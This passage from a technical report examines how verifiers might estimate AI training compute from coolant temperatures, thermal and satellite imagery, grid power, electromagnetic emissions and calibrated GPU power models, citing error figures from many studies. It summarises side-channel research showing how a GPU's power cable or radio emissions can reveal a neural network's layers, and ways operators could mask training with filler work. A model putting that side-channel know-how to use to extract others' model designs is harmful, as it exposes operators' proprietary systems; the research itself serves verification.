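The pipes add further delay. In a loop with 2,000 kg of water flowing at 24 kg/s, the water takes about 80 seconds to go around, and heat from many racks mixes on the way. Coolant temperatures can therefore show, to within about a minute, when a job started or stopped, but not the individual steps of a training run.

The lag hardly affects the total over a long period. If the 2,000 kg of water is 10 K warmer at the end of the week than at the start, the measured total leaves out about 84 MJ of heat still stored in the water. A one-megawatt load produces that much heat in 84 seconds.

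### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation a surface gives off and converts it into a temperature. It needs no contact with the equipment, but several things limit what a verifier can learn from it.

Converting an infrared reading to a temperature depends on the surface's emissivity, which is the radiation it emits as a share of the most any surface could emit at that temperature. Painted surfaces have a high emissivity, but polished metal has a very low one and mostly reflects infrared from its surroundings, so a hot metal pipe can look cool. Even with a painted surface, an analyst who assumes an emissivity 5% too high will underestimate how much warmer the surface is than its surroundings by about 5%.

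The camera also measures temperature rather than heat flow. A server's exhaust can be cooler because the server is doing less work or because its fans are moving more air. The camera cannot distinguish the two, and the operator controls the fans. It detects only surfaces in its line of sight, and walls and ordinary window glass block thermal infrared. With liquid cooling, most of the heat leaves through pipes, which may be insulated.

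A thermal camera outside a data center can show which cooling units are warm. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images and video from drones to help tell when a data center has started operating and what types of cooling and power equipment it has. These things are much easier to determine than how many megawatts the data center is using.

### Estimating capacity from satellite images

Cooling equipment also allows estimates from much farther away. Modern AI data centers produce so much heat that their cooling units usually stand on the roof or around the building, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI identifies the type of unit, then counts the units and their fans. It has fitted statistical models to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which relate features such as the number and diameter of the fans to cooling capacity. It then calculates:

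IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, the images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to almost exactly the same figure using an industry formula, the coolant equation with an assumed temperature rise of about 5.5 K. The match supports the model's estimate of the towers' cooling capacity, but not of how much heat they actually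 remove.

Other records help check the images. Air-quality permits often list the number and size of the backup generators, which operators often size to match peak demand. For each building at Abilene, six sources of evidence gave totals between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. If Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it multiplies that number by the server power per chip and adds 14% for other IT equipment. It considers this more reliable than counting fans.

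Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the cooling model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. When Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure, but it had tuned the model partly on the same data. It gives an IT power estimate an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The model does not cover standard Amazon buildings because they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

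A verifier would also struggle to repeat the work independently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyze the images.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives about 946 MW of IT power for xAI's Colossus 2, which made it the largest AI data center in operation in September 2026. By November, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had passed it, with about 1,037 MW. With an uncertainty of a factor of 1.4 either way, Colossus 2 could have anywhere from about 680 to 1,320 MW, so it is uncertain which site is larger.

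These figures measure a site's capacity rather than its actual use. A site has the same cooling towers whether its chips are training a model or sitting idle, and Epoch AI warns that a site may not always run at full capacity. To estimate computing capacity, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by their published peak performance in 8-bit formats, which gives an upper limit on what the site could compute.

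Power is only a rough guide even to computing capacity, because chips differ in efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a November 2026 revision that cut the estimates for Huawei's Horinger site from 184 to 170 MW and from the equivalent of 89,000 H100s to 81,000. The revised estimates work out to about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. In Meta's plan, one GB200 does the work of 2.4 H100s, or about 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent. The two figures use different measures of performance, and the first may include cooling, but the gap is probably at least twofold.

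### Equipment that smooths the load

Large training runs make a site's power draw swing sharply, and the equipment operators install to protect the grid weakens the link between power and computation. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) explain these swings in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. Thousands of GPUs compute at the same time, drawing close to their rated power, then all pause to exchange results and drop towards idle. In a large data center, the total can swing by tens of megawatts. In the run they analyzed, most of the variation was at 0.2 to 3 cycles a second, close to frequencies at which power lines and generators can resonate. Utilities may therefore limit how fast and how far a customer's load can change.

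Choukse and colleagues compare several ways to meet such limits:

- **Filler work.** Software watches each GPU and starts extra matrix multiplications whenever activity drops. Their version could keep a GPU at up to 100% of its rated power and slowed the training job by less than 5%.
- **A power floor in the chip.** The GB200 can hold its own power above a chosen minimum, up to 90% of its rating, and can stay there for a set time after work stops. In a simulation based on a real training run, a 90% floor raised energy use by 10.5%.
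- **Batteries or other storage.** Storage in each rack charges during the pauses and discharges during the computation, so the grid sees a steadier load. Unlike the other two methods, it does not burn extra energy to fill the gaps.

Storage causes the least trouble for a verifier measuring total energy use, because it changes when the site draws energy but barely changes how much it draws over a week. Even a battery that could run the 30 MW site in the worked example for an hour would shift the weekly total by no more than 0.6%. But over a few minutes, a verifier can learn little about what the chips are doing from a meter on the grid side of the battery.

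A power floor adds energy that does no useful computation. If a floor had raised the accelerators' energy use in the worked example by 10.5%, it would account for 0.22 of their 2.32 GWh. A verifier who did not know about the floor would overestimate the number of operations by 17%.

Filler work is harder to deal with because it consists of real operations. Meta uses filler that runs continuously in the GPU's matrix circuits and yields when the training job needs them. It can draw nearly 800 W per GPU and slows training by less than 3%. In a site-wide training run, it completely removed the pulses that an observer might otherwise have used to recognize the training. If pauses took up a tenth of the time, filler on 83,000 GPUs would draw up to 6.6 MW on average. A correct count of hardware operations would include the filler, even though it doesn't help to train a model.

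An operator could also claim to be running filler while doing useful work instead, and the load on the grid would look just as steady. Choukse and colleagues considered using a real low-priority job for smoothing, but worried about the delay from saving and restoring its state at each pause. An operator with something to hide might accept that delay.

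## What electromagnetic emissions and timing add

Electricity and heat readings measure little besides the amount of energy used. With electromagnetic emissions and fast readings of the supply current, a verifier can also learn when each piece of work starts and ends, how often a training run repeats its cycle, and sometimes how fast the chip's clock is running. These measurements don't give the number of operations per clock cycle, so the verifier can use timing to count operations only if they already know how much work each repetition contains.

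### Where the fields come from

Every electric current creates a magnetic field around its wire. A straight wire carrying 10 A produces about 0.4 millitesla at a distance of 5 mm, roughly eight times the Earth's field. When a chip starts a demanding task, it draws more current, and the field around its supply cable rises at the same time. The field fades quickly with distance because the current returns through a neighboring wire and the two fields nearly cancel. At 1 m from a pair of such wires 5 mm apart, the field is about 40,000 times weaker than the 0.4 millitesla near the single wire.

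A chip also emits radio waves. Its clock signal switches abruptly between two voltages at a frequency f. Such a signal is the sum of a smooth wave at f and smooth waves at 2f, 3f and so on, called harmonics. The wiring acts as an unintended antenna for all of them. A clock running at 1.41 GHz can therefore radiate at 1.41, 2.82 and 4.23 GHz, and these waves reach much farther than a cable's magnetic field.

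Activity on a chip changes the strength of its clock signal, much as an AM radio station varies the strength of its carrier wave, so the signal carries information about that activity as well as the clock's frequency. In *CLAIRVOYANCE*, Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2022) recorded this effect from the memory clock of an RTX 2080, a consumer GPU. Signals appeared around 1,700 MHz, one eighth of the memory's data rate, when the GPU ran a neural network, but not when the system was idle. Their strength followed the memory traffic closely enough that different types of network layer produced recognizably different patterns.

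A coil around the supply cable can track the slower changes in current that AI work produces, but measuring the chip's clock from its radio waves takes an antenna and a radio receiver. Capacitors on the accelerator board smooth out current changes anywhere near the speed of the clock, so only slower patterns reach the cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that most of the signal from AI work in the supply current of an H200 lies below 20 kHz, tens of thousands of times lower than the chip's clock frequency.

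### Reading the clock frequency

Measuring a chip's clock frequency would lower the estimate of its maximum computing speed, as with the H100 whose slowed clock limited it to 74% of its published peak. The frequency also gives some indication of the voltage, and therefore of the energy per operation.

It is hard to read a chip's clock speed reliably from its emissions. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, placed an antenna 25 cm from an RTX 4090, another consumer GPU, while it ran a small language model. With 32 inputs in a batch, the chip ran at 2,565 MHz and the antenna picked up its signal at that frequency. With 128 inputs, monitoring software reported a clock of 2,865 MHz, but the emission at that frequency was negligible, and the signal at 2,565 MHz was only slightly weaker than before. Horvath and colleagues suggest that the clock was jumping between the two frequencies.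 If the software was right, a verifier relying on the antenna would have put the clock about 10% too low.

Horvath and colleagues found that the memory clock's emissions are much stronger than those of the processor's clock, which makes them easier to pick up. But they are less useful, because memory can run at a fixed speed while the processor's clock varies. Manufacturers also deliberately vary some clock frequencies slightly to spread the emitted energy over a wider band and meet interference rules. Liang and colleagues could reverse this spreading, but they first had to record its pattern from a GPU of the same model.

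An observer who knows a chip's exact clock frequency still doesn't know how many operations it performs per cycle. At the same frequency, the chip can be using its matrix circuits, using its much slower general-purpose circuits or waiting for data. The strength of the emission isn't enough to determine the number either, because it changes with the position of the antenna, with memory traffic and, slightly, with the numbers the chip is processing.

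### Reading a network from its power cable

In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration of how much a GPU's magnetic field reveals. They placed a $3 sensor within millimeters of the power cable and took 47,000 readings a second while the GPU ran a network.

The method works because a GPU runs a network's kernels one after another. Between kernels the chip idles briefly, so its current drops, which weakens the field. These drops mark where each kernel starts and ends, and the shape of the signal in between depends on what the kernel does. Maia and colleagues trained a classifier on signals from 500 networks whose kernels they knew, then tested it on 64 others.

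On a Titan V, the classifier identified the right type of kernel for 96.8% of the readings. It did best on convolutions, the heavy arithmetic of image networks, which made up three quarters of the test readings. It recognized some short, light kernels only about half the time, but those kernels do so few operations that the mistakes would hardly affect a count of the total. The method recovered the whole sequence of layers correctly for 40 of the 64 networks. Maia and colleagues then estimated the settings of the convolutional layers, such as their sizes, with 96–97% accuracy.

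This is close to a count of operations, since the number of operations in a layer follows from its dimensions. But Maia and colleagues assumed an attacker who submits the input and knows its size. A larger batch of inputs strengthens the field until the batch occupies the whole chip, after which increasing the batch only makes each kernel last longer. A long kernel could therefore come from a large layer with a small batch or a smaller layer with a larger batch. The attacker can work out the layer's size from the known batch size, but a verifier watching someone else's chip may not know the size of either.

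The classifier also needs training data from similar hardware. When Maia and colleagues trained it on one GTX 1080 and tested it on another, it classified 94.5% of readings correctly. On GPU models missing from the training data, accuracy ranged from 61% for the oldest to 94% for one closely related to those in the data.

### Range, shielding and neighboring chips

Radio emissions are detectable from several meters away. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), Xiao, Feng and colleagues used an antenna tuned to 5 GHz to record five consumer GPUs, then tested a classifier on signals from networks it had not seen. At the default distance of 1 m, it identified the layer type correctly for 97.6% of the signal on average. The table compares this with results from other distances and sensors. The results measure different things, so only the two rows from Xiao and colleagues are directly comparable.

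| Study | GPU | Position of the sensor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues | Titan V | Millimeters from the power cable | Right kernel type for 96.8% of readings |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | H200 | Coil around the supply cables | Right class of work for 97% of recordings |
| Horvath and colleagues | RTX 4090 | 1 m away, behind glass | Faint traces of single parameters, after 2 million recordings |
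| Liang and colleagues | RTX 2080 | 2 m away, behind an office wall | Most of the important layer patterns visible after filtering |
| Xiao and colleagues | RTX 3060 Ti | 5 m away | Right layer type for about 87% of the signal |
| Xiao and colleagues | RTX 3060 Ti | 7 m away | Right layer type for 42% of the signal |

Ordinary walls made little difference, and Xiao and colleagues still identified more than 90% of the signal correctly through wood, glass and concrete. A Wi-Fi access point 1 m from the GPU, transmitting close to the frequency the researchers were using, cut accuracy by about 9 percentage points, but at 2 m it had almost no effect.

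Horvath and colleagues say, however, that metal shielding would stop the long-range leakage altogether, and servers have metal cases and stand in metal racks. All of the radio measurements in the table come from consumer cards rather than data center equipment, and for the 25 cm recordings, Horvath and colleagues removed the computer's glass panel. Data center accelerators also use a different type of memory, mounted in the same package as the processor, so their emissions may differ in frequency and strength. A verifier would probably need an antenna inside the server case.

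Neighboring chips are also a problem for antennas. A hall full of identical accelerators has thousands of sources near the same frequencies, and an antenna a few meters away would receive them all at once. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the GPUs but leave this to future work. Sensors on the power cables avoid most of this problem, but each accelerator needs its own sensor. Maia and colleagues found that several GPUs in one machine did not interfere as long as their power cables were more than 7 mm apart. Overlap may matter less for a training job that synchronizes thousands of chips, because all the chips follow the same timing pattern.

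Operators also have a legitimate reason to refuse such sensors. Most of these experiments demonstrated how to steal a model's design, and a verifier's probe could be used the same way. Taking fewer readings per second would not necessarily prevent this. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded at 10 million readings a second and found that their classifier worked nearly as well after they reduced the rate 256-fold, to about 39,000. Maia and colleagues recovered entire networks at a rate only slightly higher than that.

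Sound carries a weaker version of the same information. Coils and capacitors in power circuits vibrate slightly as the current through them changes. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), which combined electromagnetic and timing signals to distinguish networks on a small GPU, lists sound among the physical signals that can leak secrets. Maia and colleagues cite earlier research that recovered encryption keys from audio recordings. In a server hall, the fans would probably drown out most of the sound from the power circuits. At best, a microphone would pick up the timing of changes in current, which a current probe can measure directly.

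### Counting by the rhythm of training

Training repeats a step made up of a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimizer update, in which the software adjusts the parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the update distinguished training most from other work. They expect memory speed to limit the update, which moves a lot of data and does little arithmetic, so the chip draws less power and the current briefly dips. Since this happens once per step, a verifier could count steps by counting the dips.

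To turn steps into operations, the verifier multiplies them by the work in each one. With the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token, this gives:

operations = steps × 6 × parameters × tokens per step

Suppose an operator declares a model with 7 billion parameters and 4 million tokens per step. Each step needs about 1.7×10^17 FLOP. If the verifier observes one step every 2 seconds, the rate is 8.4×10^16 FLOP/s, and a week of training uses 5.1×10^22 FLOP. At this pace, the run would take nearly four years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

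Timing adds almost no error to this result. A verifier who missed one step in a thousand would undercount by 0.1%, whereas the energy per operation in the 30 MW example was uncertain by a factor of six. But the model size and the number of tokens per step come from the operator's declaration. If each step really contained 8 million tokens, the true count would be twice as high, even though the dips would still come every 2 seconds.

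The hardware does limit how large each step can be. If the operator has 256 H100s, they could do at most 5.1×10^17 fp16 operations in 2 seconds, so the declared step corresponds to a utilization of 33%. That utilization is ordinary, so the declaration is plausible, but the steps could also be up to three times as large as declared. An inventory of chips and hours would give the same limit, so counting steps has not tightened it.

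Timing is better at revealing changes. If the operator doubled the tokens per step on the same chips with the same software, each step would take about twice as long. A verifier who had once confirmed the size of a step could notice a later change from the timing alone, if the number of chips stayed the same. Unchanged timing is weaker evidence that the step size is unchanged, because an operator could add chips or improve the software while making each step larger.

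Some training runs complicate the formula:

- **Recomputation.** The formula gives model operations. In the example, repeating the whole forward pass would bring each step to 2.2×10^17 hardware operations.
- **Mixture-of-experts models.** These use only some of their parameters for each token, so the verifier needs the number of active parameters rather than the total.
- **Gradient accumulation.** The software goes through several forward and backward passes before each update. Counting only the updates is still correct if the declared tokens per step cover all of those passes.

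The same approach works for text generation, where each new token takes one forward pass. In recordings by Horvath and colleagues, the tokens, from one to five, could be counted by looking at the signal, and the first took longer than the rest. The number of requests in the batch was harder to determine, because larger batches took longer but not in proportion to their size. A pass serving 64 requests does about 64 times as many operations as a pass serving one, so an estimate of operations based on counting passes could be wrong by more than an order of magnitude if the batch size is unknown.

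A verifier might even follow training steps from a site's electricity meter, unless the operator has smoothed the load. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) by simulating the power draw of a data center in which one large job runs alongside smaller ones. They let the length of the training steps drift over time, as it might in a real run. Their detector tracks the steps' rhythm as it drifts and can pick out training among inference work (running finished models). This is evidence that the method can still work when the rhythm changes, but a simulation shows little about how well the detector would work on a real meter.

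### Recognizing the kind of work

Several recent studies use power or current signals to classify the type of work a chip is doing, which is easier than measuring the amount. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil around the positive supply cables of one H200 and made 930 recordings, each 5 seconds long. The recordings covered training and inference on 17 open language models, plus 25 other workloads, including an idle GPU. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, and was right 97% of the time on models left out of its training data.

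Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy on nine NVIDIA GPU models. They read telemetry, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second, so their method works only if the operator cannot falsify the readings. Both studies also tested training disguised as other work. Detection stayed high for most disguises but fell to around half for the hardest ones.

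*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that needs no examples of AI training. It learns only the current patterns of declared work, in this case generating text, reading prompts and idling, and flags anything different. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and divided the recordings into 5-second windows. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows recorded during AI training. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of the text-generation windows and 0.1% of the idle ones.

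Those results come from a single GPU running a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than current commercial models. The 99.9% figure is less reliable because only the false-alarm rates and the continuous monitoring results come from the separate test day. Kimpson also found that a classifier may not work on new recordings, even from the same type of chip. One classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp had published labeled every window of prompt reading as training, while another mislabeled only 2.4% of them that way.

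None of these studies measured how many operations ran, and the two that used coils could not have done so with the features they chose. Both Kimpson and Gargiulo and Kulp describe the signal by its pattern rather than its size, for example by how its variation divides between slow and fast changes. These features would stay the same if the current doubled at every moment. The coil does not respond to steady current, so it cannot measure the average power either.

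Kimpson's detector scores how much a window of measurements differs from the declared work. Ordinary training, hidden training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71. A higher score does not mean that more training took place. The detector was also in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. An alarm is a reason to inspect a machine, but the inspection would have to establish how much computing the machine did.

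Classification can still improve a count by showing which energy per operation to use. In the 30 MW example, the count was at least 40 times higher if the chips were running language-model layers like those in the calibration than if they were generating text for one user at a time. Classification would not remove the uncertainty within each kind of work, which comes from factors such as number format and batch size.

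Small classification errors can matter when the classes differ this much. Suppose a site spends a tenth of its energy on training and the rest on text generation, which does one fiftieth as many operations per joule. If a classifier mislabels 3% of each, the verifier will overestimate the total by about 20%, mostly because some text generation is counted as training. Averaging over a longer period may not help, because a classifier that mislabels a particular model could keep mislabeling it for as long as the model runs.

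The classes are also too broad for counting operations, because "inference" covers both processing prompts and generating text. If a verifier used the energy per operation of text generation for a site that mainly processed long prompts, they could badly undercount the operations, even if the classifier labeled every window correctly.

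## Estimating operation counts with a calibrated model

If the operator cooperates, a verifier can run programs with known operation counts on the operator's machines, measure the power the machines draw, and use the results to estimate operation counts from later power readings. When a researcher tried this in 2026 on two older GPUs, the typical error was 10–15%, depending on the version of the method. Accuracy depends mostly on how closely the new work resembles the calibration programs.

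### Calibration and inversion

Calibration finds the two unknowns in the straight-line model P = rF + P₀, which are the energy per operation r and the overhead power P₀. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run a known program at several speeds. At each speed, record the average power P and the rate of operations F, which follows from the sizes of the matrices and the running time.
2. Fit a straight line through the points. Its slope is r, and its height at zero operations is P₀.
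3. Record the power during the work in question and calculate F = (P − P₀)/r. Multiplying F by the running time gives the total.

Suppose a chip draws 230 W at 100 trillion operations a second and 380 W at 200 trillion. The extra 100 trillion operations a second take 150 W, so r is 1.5 pJ per operation, and the line reaches 80 W at zero operations. If the chip draws 350 W on a new workload, subtracting the 80 W leaves 270 W, and dividing that by 1.5 pJ gives 180 trillion operations a second. Two points are enough to draw the line, but more points average out noise and show whether the relationship is linear.

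The best way to vary the speed is to run the same program for a larger or smaller share of the time. Using a different program for each point would give an average slope that may not fit any of the programs, as in the pooled test by Kimpson and colleagues. The calibration program should therefore come from the operator's declared workload, with the same model, number format and batch size.

The calibration also must cover the loads at which the verifier will use it. Errors in the two fitted values tend to offset each other near the calibration points, but not far from them. Suppose all the calibration points lie close to 300 W, and the fit gives an overhead of 100 W and 1.36 pJ per operation when the true values are 80 W and 1.5 pJ. At 300 W, both pairs of values give 147 trillion operations a second. At 150 W, the fitted values give 37 trillion and the true ones 47 trillion, so the estimate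 is 21% too low.

### How the errors combine

If the errors in P, P₀ and r are small and independent, the error in the result is approximately:

(σ_F / F)² = (σ_P² + σ_P₀²) / (P − P₀)² + (σ_r / r)²

Each σ is the uncertainty in the quantity next to it. Suppose the power reading is 350 W ± 5%, the overhead is 80 ± 20 W, and the energy per operation is 1.5 ± 0.5 pJ. These illustrative values are similar to those measured on an A100.

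The power above overhead is 270 W. The meter contributes an error of 17.5 W and the overhead 20 W, which combine to 27 W, or 10%. The energy per operation is uncertain by 33%. Dividing the power by the energy per operation gives 1.8×10^14 operations per second ± 35%.

Almost all of this error comes from r. A perfect meter would only reduce the error from 35% to 34%, whereas knowing r exactly would reduce it to 10%. At 120 W, however, subtracting the overhead leaves only 40 W, with an error of 21 W. This 52% error is larger than the error from r and raises the total to 62%.

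The formula is only a rough guide when r is this uncertain, because dividing by r makes the range lopsided. The estimate is 270 trillion operations a second if r is 1.0 pJ, which is 50% above the central value, and 135 trillion if r is 2.0 pJ, which is 25% below it.

The errors may also be correlated. A chip running at a higher voltage than during calibration uses more energy per operation and has a higher overhead. Both raise the power reading, so the verifier overestimates the number of operations by more than if only one had changed.

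### A test on two V100s

The 2026 experiment applied this method to language-model training on a workstation with two V100s connected by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. The researcher's script trained a transformer on random tokens. Each GPU held a full copy of the model, and after every step the two exchanged and averaged their results.

The script could vary the model's size and shape, the text sequence length and the batch size. The researcher generated 91 configurations, with 3 to 32 layers and sequences of 128 to 4,096 tokens, and kept the 88 in which the GPUs were busy at least 80% of the time. Each of the 88 ran ten times in fp16. All the runs took about the same time, so differences in their totals came from speed rather than duration. Software calculated the true number of operations from the sizes of the matrices.

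The estimator used three signals from the GPUs: their power, read twice a second; the share of cycles in which main memory was active; and the number of bytes that crossed NVLink. It combined them in one formula:

operations = (E − a·M − b·L − P_job·t) / r

- E is the energy the GPUs used above their idle level.
- M and L are the terabytes moved to or from main memory and over NVLink, and a and b are the energy per terabyte for each.
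- P_job is the extra overhead power of running any job, and t is the job's duration.
- r is the energy per operation.

The researcher calibrated a, b, P_job and r on a random two thirds of the configurations, then used the calibrated model to estimate the operations in the remaining third. The researcher repeated this for 200 random splits.

| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Linear formula with power, memory and NVLink signals | 15.1% |
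| Linear formula with power and memory signals | 15.1% |
| Linear formula with power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network with all three signals | 10.4% |

The neural network had two hidden layers of 32 units each. One version estimated the operation count directly, and another corrected the estimate made from power alone. Both had the same median error.

In the linear formula, the NVLink signal made no difference and the memory signal made the estimates worse. This is surprising, since moving data uses a lot of energy. One likely reason is that the memory signal was crude. It measured only how often the memory was active, and the researcher converted this to terabytes by assuming that active memory always ran at its maximum of 900 GB a second.

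Arithmetic, memory traffic and energy also probably rose and fell together in many of these runs, which makes it hard to determine by fitting how much energy each activity used. The fitted values can then suit the calibration runs but work badly on others. This risk grows with the number of signals, and there were only about 59 configurations to calibrate on.

The formula also assumes the same energy per operation in every run. The neural network's inputs included ratios between the signals, which may have helped it distinguish types of run and adjust its estimates for each type. But the researcher did not test a neural network on power measurements alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra signals and how much from the more flexible model.

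The researcher took the results as a sign that power meters might be enough to estimate training compute. The results support this only for runs much like the calibration runs, because the same script produced the calibration and test runs on the same two chips. When the workload differed from the calibration runs, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% below the true count.

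The test was also easier than real verification in several ways:

- **Chips.** The V100 is several generations old, and two GPUs have far less communication to coordinate than a large cluster.
- **Sensor.** The power readings came from the GPUs' own sensors, which an operator could falsify. Using the same sensors for calibration and testing also cancels any constant percentage error in them.
- **Type of work.** Every run used fp16 and kept the GPUs busy, so the number format and long idle periods could not cause errors.
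- **True counts.** The software counted model operations, so the test does not show how well the method counts padding and other extra work on the chip.

The median also doesn't show how common large errors were. With all three signals, the linear formula was off by more than 20% on many configurations.

### Power models built for engineering

Engineers have developed GPU power models for much longer, to help design chips and find wasteful code. These models solve the forward problem, predicting power from a known program. Their published errors have been around 10% for over a decade. *A Survey and Measurement Study of GPU DVFS on Energy Conservation* (2016) reports a 9.9% error for GPUWattch, an early model, on general programs.

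AccelWattch, a widely used model from 2021, estimates the power of each part of a GPU from a simulation of the program or from counters on the chip. *EnergAIzer* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists its published errors as 7.5–13%, depending on the version and the GPU generation. The paper's own model has an error of about 8% on GPUs of the A100's generation. It predicts how busy each part of the chip will be from the sizes of the matrices and how the software divides them into tiles. This takes about 2 seconds, whereas a detailed simulation can take more than an hour.

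A calibrated model's error can be much higher in a new setting than its published error, even on the same type of chip. When Tran and colleagues used AccelWattch's V100 model on V100s in another cluster, its energy predictions were off by 32% on average. These cards had a power limit of 300 W instead of 250 W and a higher maximum clock speed. Tran and colleagues tried to recalibrate AccelWattch for water-cooled V100s, but the fit failed and assigned zero power to the data caches.

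AccelWattch's error on the water-cooled cards was only 17%, partly by luck. The model does not account for cooling, so it predicted the same energy for both systems. The water-cooled cards used 12% less energy on average in five test programs, which brought their true energy closer to the predictions.

### Why a small power error becomes a large operation error

A power model can be accurate mainly because it predicts the overhead well, but the overhead says nothing about how many operations ran. For a straight-line model, the two errors are related by:

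error in operations ≈ error in power × P / (P − P₀)

At 350 W with 80 W of overhead, the percentage error in operations is 1.3 times the percentage error in power, so an 8% error in power becomes a 10% error in operations. At 120 W with the same overhead, the factor is 3 and the error becomes 24%. Metering the whole server adds more overhead. If its other parts drew a constant 200 W, the factor at the higher load would rise from 1.3 to 2.

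This factor varied across the programs Tran and colleagues tested. Overhead made up about 40% of the energy in most of them, but about 80% in the recurrent neural networks, an older design that uses GPUs inefficiently. A 14% error in a model's energy estimate would mean an error of about 23% in the operation count in the first case and 70% in the second.

A benchmark of almost 3,000 training runs allows a similar calculation for several chips. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* fits a straight line between power and utilization for each of six GPUs, with utilization calculated from model operations. The table shows the four data center chips. Its last column is calculated from the others, using a line through the average results for batch sizes of 1 and 128.

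| GPU | Average error in predicting power | Power at batch sizes 1 and 128 | Utilization at batch size 128 | Error in operations at batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA L4 | 3.5% | 63 and 70 W | 22% | 34% |
| NVIDIA L40 | 7.8% | 200 and 315 W | 32% | 21% |
| NVIDIA A100 | 11.0% | 189 and 307 W | 28% | 28% |
| AMD MI210 | 13.7% | 72 and 148 W | 44% | 26% |

The L4 has the smallest error in power but the largest in operations. Its power rose by only 7 W as utilization went from 0.5% to 22%. A 3.5% error on 70 W is about 2.5 W, or about a third of that rise.

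The A100 figures also show that the estimate can be far too high when the calibration program does a different kind of work from the program being measured. Suppose a verifier measured 80 W of overhead on an idle A100 and calibrated the energy per operation at batch size 128. At batch size 1, the chip drew 189 W, which the verifier would convert to a utilization of about 13%. Actual utilization was 0.4%, because the chip spent most of its time and energy moving data.

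Knowing the GPU, number format and batch size reduces the power error considerably. Fitting a separate line for each combination cut the benchmark's average error to about 1%. However, each line was fitted to only six configurations, three models at two text lengths each, and text length had no measurable effect. The 1% error was also measured on the same data used for the fit, so it is weak evidence of how well the line would work for a new model.

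Forward models also receive information, such as matrix shapes, that a verifier with only a power meter does not have. Lee and colleagues measured two matrix products that took about the same time and had the same number of tiles, but one drew 197 W and the other 236 W. The second product's matrix shapes made worse use of the cache, so it fetched more data from main memory. A model given the shapes can predict this difference. If the two products did the same number of operations, a verifier who subtracted 80 W from each reading and used the same energy per operation for both would estimate 33% more operations for the second.

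### Using a calibration on a different chip

Calibration would take less work if the results from one chip model carried over to others. Several studies have tested whether they do for power, with mixed results. Lee and colleagues predicted the H100's power with 7% error and that of a GPU from NVIDIA's Lovelace generation with 13% error. Their method adjusts for published differences between chips, such as the number of processor blocks and the memory bandwidth.

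*WattGPU* (Fadel Argerich, Fürst and Patiño-Martínez, 2026) predicted the average power of eight data center GPUs running language models, using only published specifications of the chips and the models. For each GPU, the predictor was trained on data from the other seven. The median error was at most 3.4% when the GPU processed a large batch of requests at full speed, and at most 13.5% when requests arrived at random times.

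Another result from the same test suggests that the power model isn't good enough for verification, despite the 3.4%. Fadel Argerich and colleagues scored how well it ranked power draws, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. It scored 0.95 for ranking GPUs running the same language model, but only 0.40 for ranking language models on the same GPU. The 0.40 is more relevant to a verifier, who already knows which GPU is running and needs to distinguish between workloads on it.

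Other comparisons suggest that a single correction factor may not be enough. *CARB* (2026) compares the energy that image networks used on two consumer GPUs, the RTX 3080 and RTX 5090. The best fit multiplies the newer card's energy by 1.61 and adds a constant, so a multiplier alone would be wrong for very light or very heavy work. In the training benchmark, each extra percentage point of utilization took 1.21 W on the MI210 and 4.49 W on the A100. The A100's higher peak speed explains part of this gap, but after adjusting for each card's fp16 peak, the energy per operation still differs by about a factor of two.

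A short calibration on the new hardware may be a good compromise. Tran and colleagues tried this with their air-cooled and water-cooled V100s. They measured the energy of a random 10% of instructions on the water-cooled cards and estimated the rest from the air-cooled results. The average error was 13%, about the same as the 14% they got from measuring every instruction. This was an easy case, since both systems used the same chip model.

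All these tests predict power or energy from known work. They do not show how accurately a verifier could estimate operations on an unfamiliar chip, and the larger errors in the previous table suggest this would be harder.

### Adding up thousands of chips

Some errors become negligible when a verifier adds up many chips, while others stay the same however many there are. If each of N chips has an independent error and all of them also have one error in common, the percentage error in the total is:

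total error² = shared error² + individual error² / N

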